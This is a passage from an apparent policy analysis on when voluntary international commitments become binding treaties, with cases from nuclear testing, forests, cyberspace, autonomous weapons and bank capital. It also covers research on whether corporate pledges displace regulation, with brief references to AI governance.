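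Abbott and Snidal hope that a trial period will let states learn about their partners. The Americans learned from the moratorium that a promise without inspections could give a rival time to prepare in secret, and they became less willing to rely on promises. The moratorium was probably still better than no restraint, since the three powers carried out no known nuclear explosions for almost three years. But it did little to build trust, and the two sides had to base their next agreement on something else.

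The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed on a test ban by leaving out underground tests, which they could not check remotely. Each side could detect explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water with its own equipment, without entering the other's territory. For underground tests, the Soviet Union was offering two or three inspections a year by early 1963, while the United States wanted at least seven. The United States and Britain had already proposed a draft ban in August 1962 that left out underground tests and needed no inspectors.

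The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 gave both leaders a strong reason to reduce the danger between them. On 10 June 1963 Kennedy announced that the United States would not be the first to resume tests in the atmosphere, and that talks would take place in Moscow. In early July the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, accepted a partial ban. The negotiators met on 15 July and agreed on a text ten days later. The three powers signed it on 5 August, and it entered into force on 10 October.

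Kennedy's new promise was also voluntary, but he made it a few weeks before a negotiation that both governments wanted, and other countries could check from abroad whether the United States was keeping it. The Moscow talks also drew on the previous five years of work, which had given negotiators a draft and allowed scientists to establish which kinds of test a state could detect alone. Without this, the leaders might have spent the period of goodwill after the Cuban missile crisis arguing about inspections again.

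Intergovernmentalism still explains the timing best. Scholars describe a similar pattern in the later Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works, reports an argument by Boudreaux and colleagues that the treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both gained from stopping the spread of the bomb. A 1946 American plan for international control of atomic energy had failed because the Soviet Union thought it would lock in American dominance.

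The Partial Test Ban Treaty restricted nuclear testing less than it appeared to. The United States and the Soviet Union moved their tests underground and conducted more tests after 1963 than before. The treaty greatly reduced fallout, the main reason the public had turned against testing, but hardly slowed the development of new weapons. France and China did not sign.

A complete ban took another 33 years, and this time voluntary work contributed more. In 1976 the Conference on Disarmament, the main negotiating forum in Geneva, formed a group of scientific experts to design a worldwide exchange of earthquake data. The group ran large trials from 1984, during one of the worst periods of the Cold War, and its work became the basis for the treaty's monitoring system. As the Cold War ended, governments also stopped testing voluntarily. The Soviet Union declared a moratorium in 1991, and the US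 Congress imposed one in 1992.

Negotiations on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty began in 1994. India blocked the final text in Geneva, so Australia took it to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it on 10 September 1996 by 158 votes to 3. The treaty cannot enter into force until 44 named states with nuclear reactors or research programmes have ratified it. The US Senate voted against ratification in 1999, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The treaty is still not in force because it lacks ratification by nine of the 44, including the United States, China and India.

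The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is not in force, but its preparatory commission in Vienna has built a network of more than 300 monitoring stations and laboratories, and the stations detected all six North Korean tests between 2006 and 2017. Haas's spillover theory helps explain how international staff gained equipment, data and expertise before the treaty took effect. Intergovernmentalism helps explain why they still cannot carry out the on-site inspections it provides for, because the treaty must first enter into force and any one of the 44 governments whose ratification it requires can prevent that by staying out.

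The voluntary moratoria have held far better than the one of 1958. India and Pakistan tested in 1998, and from then until at least 2023 North Korea was the only country known to have set off a nuclear explosion. The established nuclear powers had already learned most of what they needed from more than a thousand American tests and several hundred Soviet ones, and they could maintain their weapons with computer simulations and laboratory experiments. Keeping their promise therefore required fairly little sacrifice, and a monitoring system was in place to detect violations.

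## Voluntary regimes that stayed voluntary, and what separates the two groups

Governments have also worked for years on some subjects without moving from voluntary commitments to a treaty. The best-known examples include forests, multinational companies, state conduct in cyberspace and autonomous weapons. The Basel rules on bank capital are an unusual case, because most countries wrote them into national law without making them binding on one another.

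### Forests

In July 1990 G7 leaders called for a global convention on forests, to be finished by 1992, the year of the Earth Summit in Rio. Their main concern was tropical deforestation. Malaysia, India and other developing countries refused. They regarded forests as a national resource, noted that Europe and North America had cleared much of their own, and asked who would pay them for the timber they did not cut. Some also suspected that rich countries wanted tropical trees to absorb carbon dioxide so they could keep burning coal and oil.

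Governments at Rio settled for a statement of forest principles that set no targets and has a title that begins "Non-legally binding". In it they affirmed each state's sovereign right to use its forests and agreed in general terms to manage them sustainably.

Several countries then changed sides, but the result was the same. In the 1990s Canada, a large timber exporter, campaigned for a convention, and Malaysia came to support one. An agreed standard for sustainable forestry might have protected their exports against boycotts. The United States, which had joined the G7's call for a convention in 1990, now opposed it, and so did Brazil. Many environmental groups also opposed it because they expected a weak treaty that would legitimise existing logging.

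In 2000 governments set up a permanent UN Forum on Forests and asked it to consider a legal framework within five years. The forum produced a second non-binding text, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2007. The text set four shared objectives, including an end to the worldwide loss of forest cover, and governments aimed to make progress on them by 2015, when the world was still losing forest. European governments' talks on a regional treaty ended in 2013 without agreement. Schmitter would probably call the UN forum encapsulated, since it has met for a quarter of a century and has a secretariat but no power over anyone.

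Importing countries did pass binding laws. The United States banned trade in illegally logged timber in 2008, and the EU adopted a similar law in 2010. Both laws rely on the exporting country's definition of illegal logging, so they do nothing to stop a government from permitting more logging.

### Multinational companies

The UN's attempt to regulate multinational companies began after the American press revealed in 1972 that ITT, a telephone company with large interests in Chile, had offered the CIA money in 1970 to keep Salvador Allende from becoming president. Chile took the matter to the UN, which created a Commission on Transnational Corporations in 1974 and a research centre to support it. Negotiations on a code of conduct began in 1977.

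Developing countries wanted companies to obey local law, stay out of politics and disclose more about their business. The companies' home countries, such as the United States, Britain and Japan, wanted governments to make promises too, above all to pay compensation when they nationalised foreign property. They also insisted that any code for companies be voluntary, and they had already adopted voluntary guidelines of their own through the OECD in 1976. By the mid-1980s negotiators had settled most of the text, but not these points. But the debt crisis had left many developing countries short of foreign investment, and they were losing interest in restricting it. In 1992 the UN gave up on the code and stopped running its research centre as a separate body.

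The case fits Shaffer and Pollack's argument about conflicts over who gains, because the two sides disagreed about who should have duties, and better monitoring would not have helped. Governments could make binding law on foreign investment at the time. The number of bilateral treaties protecting investors rose from fewer than 400 at the end of the 1980s to more than 1,800 ten years later. Capital-exporting countries wanted these treaties, and developing countries signed them to attract money.

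Later UN efforts met similar resistance. In 2003 a group of UN experts drafted norms that would have given companies direct human rights duties. Governments replied the next year that they had not asked for the draft and that it had no legal standing. The Secretary-General then appointed John Ruggie, a political scientist, to find something that governments and companies would accept. His Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed without a vote in 2011, create no new legal obligations. In 2014 the Council voted 20 to 14, with 13 abstentions, to start work on a treaty. The United States, Japan and the EU members on the Council voted against, and the talks were still going on in 2025.

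Some national legislatures have moved faster. France in 2017 and Germany in 2021 passed laws based on Ruggie's idea of due diligence, under which a company must look for abuses in its operations and supply chains and deal with them.

### State conduct in cyberspace

Russia proposed a binding agreement on cybersecurity at the UN in 1998, according to RUSI's *UN Norms*, but could not get consensus. Governments instead studied the subject in a series of groups. Dominioni and Persi Paoli (2026), in *Unpacking the United Nations Open-Ended Working Group on ICT*, count since 2004 six groups of government experts, four of which reached consensus, and two working groups.

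The main result came in 2015, when experts from twenty countries agreed on eleven voluntary norms. For example, a state should not damage another country's critical infrastructure or knowingly let others launch attacks from its territory. That December, hackers cut off electricity to more than 200,000 people in western Ukraine. The American and British governments later blamed Russian military intelligence. Russia, which had sent an expert to the group that wrote the norms, denied it.

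The next expert group failed in 2017 because its members could not agree to affirm that the right of self-defence and the laws of war apply to cyber operations. The Cuban expert argued that affirming this would help legitimise military action in cyberspace. Western experts thought the governments that refused wanted to be free to act without constraint.

This disagreement persisted through the second working group, which met from 2021 to 2025 and received more than 3,200 statements from governments. Many governments hold that existing international law already covers what states do online. Russia, China, Iran, Cuba and a few others question how far it applies and want a new treaty. According to the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, negotiators reached consensus on the final report in July 2025 by removing references to a possible treaty in exchange for removing language from earlier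 reports that had reaffirmed existing law. They also dropped a voluntary checklist for carrying out the 2015 norms. A proposed subgroup on international law failed because some governments feared that others would use it to draft a treaty.

Western governments wanted the UN cyber norms to stay voluntary. *A Lack of Action in UN Cyber Discussions* (Weber, 2025) describes it as a success for Germany and its partners that the new permanent body, the Global Mechanism, will not advance Russia's treaty proposal. So the norms have stayed voluntary partly because their supporters distrust the governments asking for a treaty and would have little chance of verifying compliance. Tracing a cyberattack can take months, and a government that publishes its evidence may reveal its own spying methods.

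Two decades of talks have given governments a directory of officials to call in a crisis. They have also led states to set out their legal positions, and *The future of international law in cyberspace needs more diverse voices* (Khotcholava, 2026) reports that 37 have published their views on how international law applies in cyberspace. Abbott and Snidal expect this kind of learning from soft law, but governments have mostly learned in more detail where they disagree. The Global Mechanism held its first substantive plenary in July 2026. UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security* reports that some delegations questioned the chair's right to choose the leaders of its two thematic groups, and that governments argued over which outside organisations could attend.

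Governments did agree on binding rules against cybercrime in December 2024, when the General Assembly adopted a convention that Russia had also proposed. The convention requires its parties to outlaw certain acts and help one another's investigators, but it puts no new limits on their own cyber operations.

### Autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without human intervention. Governments discuss these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty to which they can add protocols on particular arms. In 1995 they added one that banned lasers designed to blind people, before any army had used such lasers widely.

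According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the convention's parties held informal expert meetings from 2014 to 2016 and then set up a formal group of experts. In 2019 they endorsed eleven guiding principles from the group, including that the laws of war apply fully to autonomous weapons and that humans remain responsible for decisions to use them. Hardly any government disputed these points, so the principles required little of them.

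The parties have changed the group's instructions only gradually. In 2021 they told it to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (UN, 2022). From 2023 it was to formulate elements of an "instrument", without prejudging what kind (UN, 2025). The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to its chair in a UN transcript.

By then most parties wanted a treaty. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) counts 76 states in favour of negotiations, including 70 of the convention's 128 parties. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, had set 2026 as the deadline for starting talks on binding rules. But the parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. At their review conference in November, they agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing to make it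 binding, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes the last night in detail. He works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, so his account is partisan. The majority began the week with a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol. To win over Russia and the United States, it gave up the word "protocol" and accepted an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning, the text still contained the word "negotiate" and mentioned "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia objected to both, and by half past three they had been removed. The text now used the same verb as in 2021, "elaborate", but applied it to an instrument instead of possible measures.

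Moravcsik's theory fits this outcome closely. Russia would have lost little if the conference had ended with no agreement, so the majority could only make concessions until Russia accepted. Governments that want a stricter rule could negotiate elsewhere. Supporters of bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions did this, concluding treaties in 1997 and 2008, but the United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty.

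### Bank capital

In June 1974 the West German bank Herstatt collapsed during the trading day and left foreign banks unpaid. The central bank governors of the leading industrial countries responded by creating a committee of bank supervisors, which meets in Basel and says its decisions have no legal force. In 1988 the committee agreed that international banks should hold capital, roughly the money their owners lose before anyone else, equal to at least 8 percent of their risk-weighted assets. Loans to companies counted in full, home mortgages at half their value, and the bonds of rich governments at zero, so a bank with $100 million in each had $150 million in risk-weighted assets and needed $12 million in capital.

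This was more precise than most treaties, and some banks had to change a good deal to meet it. Japanese banks held little capital, which helped them lend cheaply abroad, and their American and British competitors complained. In January 1987 the United States and Britain announced their own joint standard. Foreign banks had reason to fear they would have to meet it to do business in New York and London, and Japan and the other members soon accepted a common rule. More than 100 countries eventually adopted the 1988 standard, and the EU made it law for its members.

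The supervisors did not need a treaty because they already had the power to impose the rule at home. They could also refuse licences to foreign banks that fell short. A non-binding text was also easier to revise, and the committee replaced or extended its rules in 2004 and 2010. But a government can depart from the rules without breaking international law. In 2014 the committee's reviewers found the EU's version materially out of line with the agreed standard, and the EU suffered no formal penalty. The EU, Britain and the United States all missed the agreed date of January 2023 for the latest rules.

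### The nine cases compared

The table compares these cases with the four that ended in strict treaties. "Cost of complying" is what the leading states would have lost under the proposed rule, allowing for any substitutes. "Years" is the time from the first voluntary text or practice to the binding one, or to December 2026 if there is none. For ozone, the count starts with the vague Vienna Convention, and for companies, with the 1977 negotiations.

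| Case | Leading states felt the harm | Cost of complying | Number of producers | Means to penalise outsiders | Triggering event | Ability to verify | Standing secretariat | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Became binding** | | | | | | | | |
| Ozone | Yes | Low | Few firms | Yes | Partly | Good | Yes | 2 |
| Hazardous chemicals | Little | Low | Many firms | No | No | Fair | Yes | 9 |
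| Nuclear accidents | Yes | Low | About 25 states | No | Yes | Good | Yes | 1 |
| Nuclear tests (partial ban) | Yes | Low | Four states | No | Partly | Good | No | 5 |
| **Stayed voluntary** | | | | | | | | |
| Forests | Little | High | Many states | Some | No | Good | Yes | 34 |
| Multinational companies | Little | High | Many firms | No | Yes | Fair | Until 1992 | 49 |
| Cyberspace | Yes | High | Many states | No | Yes | Poor | Since 2026 | 11 |
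| Autonomous weapons | Little so far | High | Few states, rising | No | No | Poor | Small | 7 |
| **National law only** | | | | | | | | |
| Bank capital | Yes | Medium | Few countries at first | Yes | Yes | Good | Yes | 38 |

How much governments had to give up to comply is the only factor that separates every treaty from every regime that stayed voluntary. Governments that signed gave up fairly little. For instance, the nuclear powers could still test underground, and chemical exporters only had to respect other countries' import decisions. Governments that refused would have lost timber income, useful cyber operations, a military lead or some of their companies' freedom.

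Downs, the lead author of the study on compliance and depth, gives similar examples from other subjects in a later article, *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation* (1998). For example, governments on the Paris Commission, which dealt with pollution of the north-east Atlantic, banned oil-based drilling fluids for new wells after companies had developed water-based ones. He thinks governments change their minds more often because of new technology and prices than because of long discussion.

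But negotiators partly decide how much a treaty will require of governments. The test ban required little only because they left out underground tests. Light obligations may therefore be a result of governments wanting a treaty as well as a reason they agree to one. Negotiators could also have written a forest convention with no targets, which would have required almost nothing, but they still did not agree on one. Opponents may have feared that it would grow stricter, as the ozone treaty did, and some supporters of forest protection did not want a weak convention.

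Verification separates the groups less well. All four treaties covered conduct that outsiders could check at least fairly well, while states struggle to check one another's cyber operations or the software in a weapon. But satellites have made deforestation easy to see, and this has not led to a forest treaty. Good verification is probably necessary for most strict treaties between rivals, but it does not give a government a reason to want one.

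The other conditions separate the groups poorly:

- **Harm to leading states.** Most exporters of hazardous chemicals felt little of the harm and signed anyway. The leading cyber powers are frequent victims of cyberattacks and have not agreed to a treaty.
- **Number of producers.** Few producers made the ozone talks easier, but many firms make hazardous chemicals, and only a few countries lead in autonomous weapons.
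- **Penalties for outsiders.** Among the four treaties, only the ozone protocol had them. They probably matter more for attracting members later.
- **Triggering events.** Chernobyl led to a treaty within months, but the ITT scandal led only to a commission. In 2017 NotPetya, a piece of malware that the United States and Britain blamed on Russia, did billions of dollars of damage to companies around the world, and the voluntary norms stayed voluntary.
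- **A standing secretariat.** The company code had a research centre with its own staff, and forests have had a UN secretariat since 2000. The partial test ban had neither.
- **Time.** All four treaties came within nine years of the voluntary stage. Forests and multinational companies have had decades. There is no sign in these cases that a voluntary regime becomes more likely to harden as it ages.

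In the case of the Basel rules, the leading states felt the harm, could check compliance, had a secretariat and could penalise outsiders, yet they accepted a real limit on their banks through national law rather than a treaty. These conditions may therefore affect whether governments accept a burdensome rule more than whether they make it binding under international law. The Basel supervisors could also rely to some extent on one another's self-interest, because a government that lets its banks run short of capital may have to rescue them itself.

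### How much nine cases can prove

With so few cases, a condition can separate the groups by luck. Excluding the Basel rules leaves eight cases, four of which became treaties. If a condition unrelated to the outcome is present in four of the eight, the chance that they are exactly the four that became treaties is 1 in 70, because there are 70 ways to pick four cases from eight. With eight such independent conditions, the chance that at least one separates the groups perfectly is about 11 percent. The real risk of a false pattern is higher because the grades are a matter of judgement, and anyone who knows that a treaty succeeded can easily persuade themselves that it must have been cheap.

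Scholars also know these cases well because they are famous, the ozone treaty for working and the forest principles for the public failure of an effort backed by the G7. Governments have adopted many declarations that no one expected to lead to further rules, and hardly anyone writes their history. Including more of these in the comparison would almost certainly bring the share of voluntary texts that became binding below four in nine.

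The cases also don't show what would have happened without the voluntary stage. Suppose, with invented numbers, that governments face 100 problems and start with a voluntary text on 60 of them. They end up with treaties on 12 of these 60 and on 8 of the other 40. A historian who studied only the 20 treaties would find that 12 began with a voluntary text and might conclude that such texts help, although the success rate is 20 percent with or without one.

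The comparison can also understate how much a voluntary stage helps. Governments tend to choose soft law when a treaty looks out of reach, so the 60 problems were probably harder than the 40. If so, equal success rates would mean that the voluntary stage had helped. The nuclear accident treaty is the clearest case of such help, though the earlier guidelines may only have saved time.

### Larger samples

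Most of the larger studies cover environmental treaties that already bind their members. These studies can show how treaties gain members or become more demanding, but not how often voluntary agreements become treaties.

Downs examined fifty multilateral environmental agreements in force that the United States had signed. Thirty-five had no enforcement provisions or only non-binding arbitration, five had vague provisions, and ten specified a sanction, a fine or enforcement in national law. He and his colleagues also scored each agreement for enforcement and for depth, which they estimated from how much members' behaviour had changed since signing. The two scores had a correlation of 0.74. Downs calls the measure of depth crude, and it also counts changes that would have happened without the agreement. Still, the result suggests that governments rarely accept large changes without some means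 of enforcement, which most voluntary texts lack.

Downs also criticised what he called the transformationalist view. Its supporters recommend starting with nearly universal membership, undemanding commitments, decisions by near unanimity and no coercion, because they believe discussion will gradually change what states want. The UN talks on forests and cyberspace took much the same approach. Downs reports that data from 21 environmental agreements cast doubt on whether such regimes reliably move states to deeper cooperation. Of these studies, his comes closest to addressing whether soft beginnings lead to strict rules, though his sample also consists of international agreements, not company pledges or political declarations.

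*Using Trade Provisions to Make Environmental Agreements More Dynamic* examines 647 agreements concluded between 1945 and 2015 to test whether treaties that restrict trade gain more amendments and members over time. After allowing for a treaty's age and length, each additional trade restriction goes with about 23 percent more amendments and 15 percent more countries joining later. Provisions that make trade freer have no clear effect. The link with amendments holds only for treaties with a formal amendment procedure, which suggests that a treaty needs both a way to change and companies or governments with a reason to change it, as the ozone protocol had. The study cannot rule out that ambitious negotiators choose trade restrictions and would have strengthened their treaty anyway.

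Making a rule more binding can also deter countries from joining. Spilker and Koubi studied whether 162 countries ratified 220 environmental treaties between 1950 and 2000. Countries were less likely to ratify treaties with "hard" features. Countries whose constitutions required a legislative supermajority were also less likely to ratify, which counts against Guzman and Meyer's view that ratification problems explain little about why states choose soft law. The findings suggest that a voluntary regime may lose some members if it becomes a strict treaty, and these could be the countries whose conduct matters most.

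Two other studies that include non-binding agreements point in different directions. The Carnegie Endowment (2000) reported initial findings from case studies across several fields, in which soft law supplemented binding law rather than replacing it. Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway (2023), in *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements*, studied American practice and found that non-binding agreements increasingly overshadow both treaties and the binding agreements that presidents make without the Senate. Practice may have changed in the 23 years between the two studies, at least in the United States. If it has, the governments behind many recent non-binding agreements do not intend to make them binding, and it would be a mistake to count all of these as failed treaties.

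## Whether voluntary pledges weaken the demand for law

According to the displacement view, a voluntary pledge makes a law less likely because people who wanted the law decide the problem is already being handled. Economists who study companies and national regulation have explained how this could happen.

### How a pledge can stop a law

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (1998), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, describe a three-stage game. First, firms choose how much pollution to cut voluntarily. Consumers then see the result and decide whether to spend time and money campaigning for a law. If they campaign, both sides lobby and the government sets a standard. Finally, the firms make and sell their goods.

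Voluntary pledges can displace a law because campaigning for one is expensive. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a law would prevent harm worth 100 to its supporters and cost them 60 to pass. They would gain 40 overall, so they campaign. If firms voluntarily prevent harm worth 45, the law would prevent only the remaining 55. That is less than the 60 it costs to pass, so the supporters give up and no law passes. Any voluntary reduction in harm worth more than 40 would have the same effect.

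Voluntary pledges can weaken the demand for law without fooling anyone. The law's supporters get 45 without spending anything, more than the 40 they would have gained from the law. Under the conditions Maxwell and colleagues assume, both sides end up better off.

The firms' offer depends on how much the campaign costs. If the law cost 10 to pass, the firms would have to prevent harm worth more than 90 to stop it, and they might prefer to fight it instead. If it cost 110, no law would pass anyway, so they would have no reason to offer anything. We would therefore expect firms to make this kind of pledge when a law could pass, but only at considerable cost.

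The argument that everyone gains assumes that firms cannot reverse their voluntary pollution cuts, for example because they have built cleaner factories. A company can withdraw a published AI safety policy much more easily than it can replace a factory.

The case against pledges is much stronger without this assumption, because laws are easiest to pass soon after a disaster. Suppose the law costs its supporters 60 to pass in the year after an accident and 110 once the public has moved on. In the first year, the firms' pledge prevents harm worth 45, and the remaining 55 is too little to justify the law. When the firms abandon the pledge in the third year, supporters again face harm worth 100, but the law now costs 110. A pledge can therefore block a law even if it lasts only until the chance to pass one is gone. Firms also have the most reason to make pledges when a law is close, so pledges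 would do the most damage where a law had the best chance of passing.

A pledge can also make a law easier to pass, by showing that the required changes are affordable or by dividing the companies that oppose it. If the firms' voluntary cuts also reduce the cost of passing the law from 60 to 50, the campaign is still worthwhile because the remaining harm is 55. With these numbers, the law passes if the harm the pledge prevents, minus the reduction in the campaign's cost, is less than 40. Much of the disagreement about displacement is about whether pledges reduce the remaining harm by more than they reduce the cost of the campaign.

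Maxwell and colleagues tested part of their theory on 17 toxic chemicals that the US government did not regulate. Releases fell by 40 percent from 1987 to 1992. After allowing for income, population and other differences, states with more members of conservation groups had lower releases per dollar of goods shipped. This suggests that firms do more to limit pollution when they have more reason to fear regulation, but it does not show that their efforts prevented a law. An existing law probably helped cause the cuts, since a 1986 act of Congress required companies to report their releases, which the government then published.

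### Experiments on voters, activists and officials

In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2018), Malhotra, Monin and Tomz directly tested whether voluntary action reduces support for law. They asked Americans about strict environmental rules, such as a ban on plastic food packaging or on neonicotinoids, insecticides that may harm bees. They then asked about the rule again, telling people to suppose that companies had taken a voluntary step.

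The steps varied in whether all the companies in an industry took part or only half did, and in whether the step was demanding or modest. For plastic packaging, companies would use 70 percent recycled material in the demanding version and 30 percent in the modest one. The researchers converted the answers to a scale from 0 to 100. The table uses figures from their supplement, *Supporting Information for Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2018). Each person answered questions on three issues, and the ranges cover the first, second and third issue they saw.

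| Group | People | All companies, demanding step | All companies, modest step | Half of companies, either step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters of Audubon, a bird conservation group | 2,374 | −20 to −21 | −13 to −16 | −1 to −3 |
| Signers of a climate petition | 1,722 | −17 to −19 | −10 to −13 | −1 to +1 |
| Government officials, 2015 | 923 | −11 to −12 | −7 to −10 | −2 to +1 |

The pattern was similar among 1,708 members of the public, except that they hardly distinguished between demanding and modest steps. A second sample of 608 officials saw scenarios in which 50, 55, 75, 95 or 100 percent of companies took part. Support for regulation fell by 12 to 16 points when all companies joined, 7 to 11 points at 95 percent, and 5 points or less at 75 percent.

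In a summary of the research, Malhotra (2019) describes simulations in which supporters of regulation prevailed in 68 percent of cases when companies took no voluntary action, 16 percent when the whole industry took a modest step, and 4 percent when it took a demanding one. The number of companies that took part therefore mattered more than what they did. He concludes that industry-wide greenwashing may work, and wants outside bodies to check what companies do and tell the public.

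But respondents were asked to accept that the companies had acted. In practice, voters may distrust the companies making the pledges, and they also hear critics call the pledges worthless. Only 9 percent of the officials invited to the first survey completed it, and most of those who did worked in local government.

Dana and Nadler (2019), in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, reached a different result. They ran two studies on contested business practices, such as cage-free eggs and sustainable forestry, to test whether a company's change of practice makes people think the problem is under control or draws their attention to a problem that needs a law. They found that announcing a change could raise support for legislation, although the effect depended on people's politics.

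Kim, Macey and Underhill (2023) tested this question in *Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?* with two preregistered experiments on more than 2,800 Americans, using real company material instead of hypothetical scenarios. In the first, Coca-Cola's pledges on plastic waste had no significant effect on support for laws that make customers pay a refundable deposit on bottles. The pledges improved people's opinion of the company but did not make it any better at persuading them for or against such a law.

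The second experiment was about Walmart and neonicotinoids, the subject on which Malhotra and colleagues had found the largest displacement. Support for regulation rose by about 3 points out of 100. People who read about Walmart's efforts thought the company was less likely to oppose a law, a belief associated with more support for regulation. But they also thought the problem was already being solved, which was associated with less support. These two effects, roughly those in the worked example, nearly cancelled out.

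Kim and colleagues also repeated the original test, in which the whole industry takes part. They found no effect in the full sample and a fall of less than two points among people who had clearly taken in the information. This is strong evidence that displacement in public opinion is smaller than it first appeared. It is not clear why the results differ so much, especially since Malhotra and colleagues repeated their own experiment in 2018 with about 4,000 people and again found large effects. Perhaps Americans had heard so many corporate pledges by 2023 that one more made little difference.

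The replication did not cover officials, who matter more for most laws. Kim and colleagues say that their experiments provide little evidence on whether pledges make companies more credible when they lobby regulators, or whether they persuade activists to target companies instead of lawmakers. The 2015 and 2016 surveys are still the best evidence on officials, and they suggest that pledges weaken demand for law.

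### Industries that acted together

The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme is the standard example of an industry trying to prevent regulation. Thomas Lyon, who helped develop the three-stage model, describes how the programme began in *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* (2003), an article in the magazine *Regulation*. After the Bhopal disaster, a survey by the Chemical Manufacturers Association found that Americans trusted the industry about as little as they trusted tobacco and nuclear power companies. The association feared a wave of public attacks, so it made all its members accept codes of practice on health, safety and the environment. A former president of the association called the programme "the industry's franchise to operate".

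Maxwell and colleagues cite a 1990 report that Union Carbide, whose plant had leaked at Bhopal, gave Responsible Care as a reason for refusing stricter environmental practices. But Congress passed the reporting law in 1986, and in 1990 it also required plants to plan for chemical accidents. The programme may have weakened or delayed other laws, but this is hard to show because nobody knows which laws Congress would have passed without it.

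The link is clearer in Germany, where industry openly made a pledge in exchange for avoiding a law. According to the European Environment Agency's case study *Germany*, the government and industry began discussing voluntary climate targets in 1990, but the talks had stalled by 1992. In December 1994, a few months before a UN climate conference in Berlin, the government threatened to introduce a tax on carbon and energy and an ordinance on the use of waste heat. In March 1995, fifteen industry associations promised to cut carbon dioxide emissions per unit of output by up to 20 percent between 1987 and 2005, mainly to avoid both measures. The declaration had no sanctions and set no targets for individual companies.

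German industry associations gave up very little in their voluntary climate declaration. Kübler (1998), in *German Industry's Declaration on Climate Protection*, found that industry had already achieved most of the 1996 version's commitments for 2005 by 1994 and 1995. The closure and modernisation of East German factories after reunification accounted for much of this progress. Böhringer and Frondel (2002), in *Assessing Voluntary Commitments*, studied cement, the only industry with enough data, and found no significant change from the earlier trend. They argue that outsiders can rarely tell a real effort from what a company would have done anyway, so an industry can delay regulation while giving up almost nothing.

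But the delay did not last. Critics attacked the 1995 text, and within a year the associations had dropped the words "up to", moved the baseline to 1990 and accepted an independent institute as verifier. In 2000 they agreed to deeper cuts. In return, according to the International Energy Agency's *Agreement with Industry on CO2 Emissions Cuts*, the government postponed regulation and took industry's contribution into account in its ecological tax. But a new government had already introduced that tax in 1999, and from 2005 the EU's emissions trading system put binding limits on emissions from power stations and heavy industry. The declaration may have delayed the tax by about four years, though governments had argued about one for so long that it might not have passed in 1995 anyway.

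### Companies that acted alone

Lyon contrasts Responsible Care with DuPont's conduct on CFCs. In 1988 the company said it would stop making them by 1999. Lyon thinks this promise helped bring about governments' 1990 decision to phase out CFCs, because it suggested that a phase-out would cost less than they had expected. DuPont was also ahead of its competitors in developing substitutes, so it stood to gain most from a ban.

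The aluminium company Alcoa cut its greenhouse gas emissions by 22.5 percent from their 1990 level and then testified in favour of mandatory limits. It wanted the law to give credit for past reductions, which would have made its voluntary cuts valuable.

Lyon concludes that an industry acting together usually wants to prevent a law, while a company acting alone may want one that burdens its competitors. This fits Malhotra and colleagues' finding that a voluntary step had little effect on support for regulation when only half the industry took part. Lyon's conclusion also suggests that governments can make pledges less likely to displace law by promising early movers a benefit they can collect only once a law passes, which gives some companies a reason to support it. The US government under George W. Bush promised such credits for early emissions cuts while also asking industry for voluntary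 pledges, so one policy encouraged support for a law while the other discouraged it.

A government may also start a voluntary programme because it cannot pass a law. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed an energy tax, met fierce resistance and gave up by June. Later that year it announced a climate plan based largely on subsidies and voluntary programmes. Lyon finds that American government programmes of this kind tend to appear when stronger measures have no chance, whereas industries regulate themselves when they fear a law. The existence of pledges without a law is therefore poor evidence that the pledges prevented one. Lyon still sees a danger in government programmes, because companies have more reason to fight a bill if they expect its defeat to bring them free advice and subsidies.

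### Two American frameworks

*How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* (Liu, Federation of American Scientists, 2026) compares two voluntary schemes that the Obama administration started at about the same time.

The first was about cybersecurity. In 2013 President Obama ordered the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency, to write a voluntary framework for managing cyber risks, which it published in 2014. In 2016 officials reorganised the annual audits of federal agencies around the framework's five main functions, without any new law or order. In 2017 President Trump required agencies to use the framework and report within 90 days on how they were doing so. The White House budget office could question or cut an agency's technology budget if its report was poor.

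The second scheme was the Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights, which the administration published in 2012. It listed seven rights that companies could adopt voluntarily, and Obama promised to work with Congress to put them into law. A draft bill followed in 2015, but industry thought it would hold back innovation, and consumer groups thought it had too many loopholes and would override stronger state laws. No member of Congress sponsored it.

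Liu attributes the difference to the government's leverage. The White House already controlled agencies' budgets, each agency already had a chief information officer and annual audits, and companies that wanted federal contracts had to meet the government's terms. It had no such leverage over Facebook or Google on privacy, so it needed Congress. Liu thinks the government could use its purchasing power to harden the voluntary review of frontier models that President Trump set up in June 2026 through Executive Order 14409.

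The explanation is plausible, but the two cases differ less than they seem to. The framework became mandatory for the government's own agencies, which had little power to refuse. As Liu notes, it is still voluntary for private companies that run critical infrastructure, the group it was written for. Ohio, Utah and several other states now give companies a legal defence against lawsuits over data breaches if their security follows a recognised standard such as the NIST framework. These laws reward companies for following a standard but do not require them to. Neither scheme had become a general legal duty for private companies by 2026.

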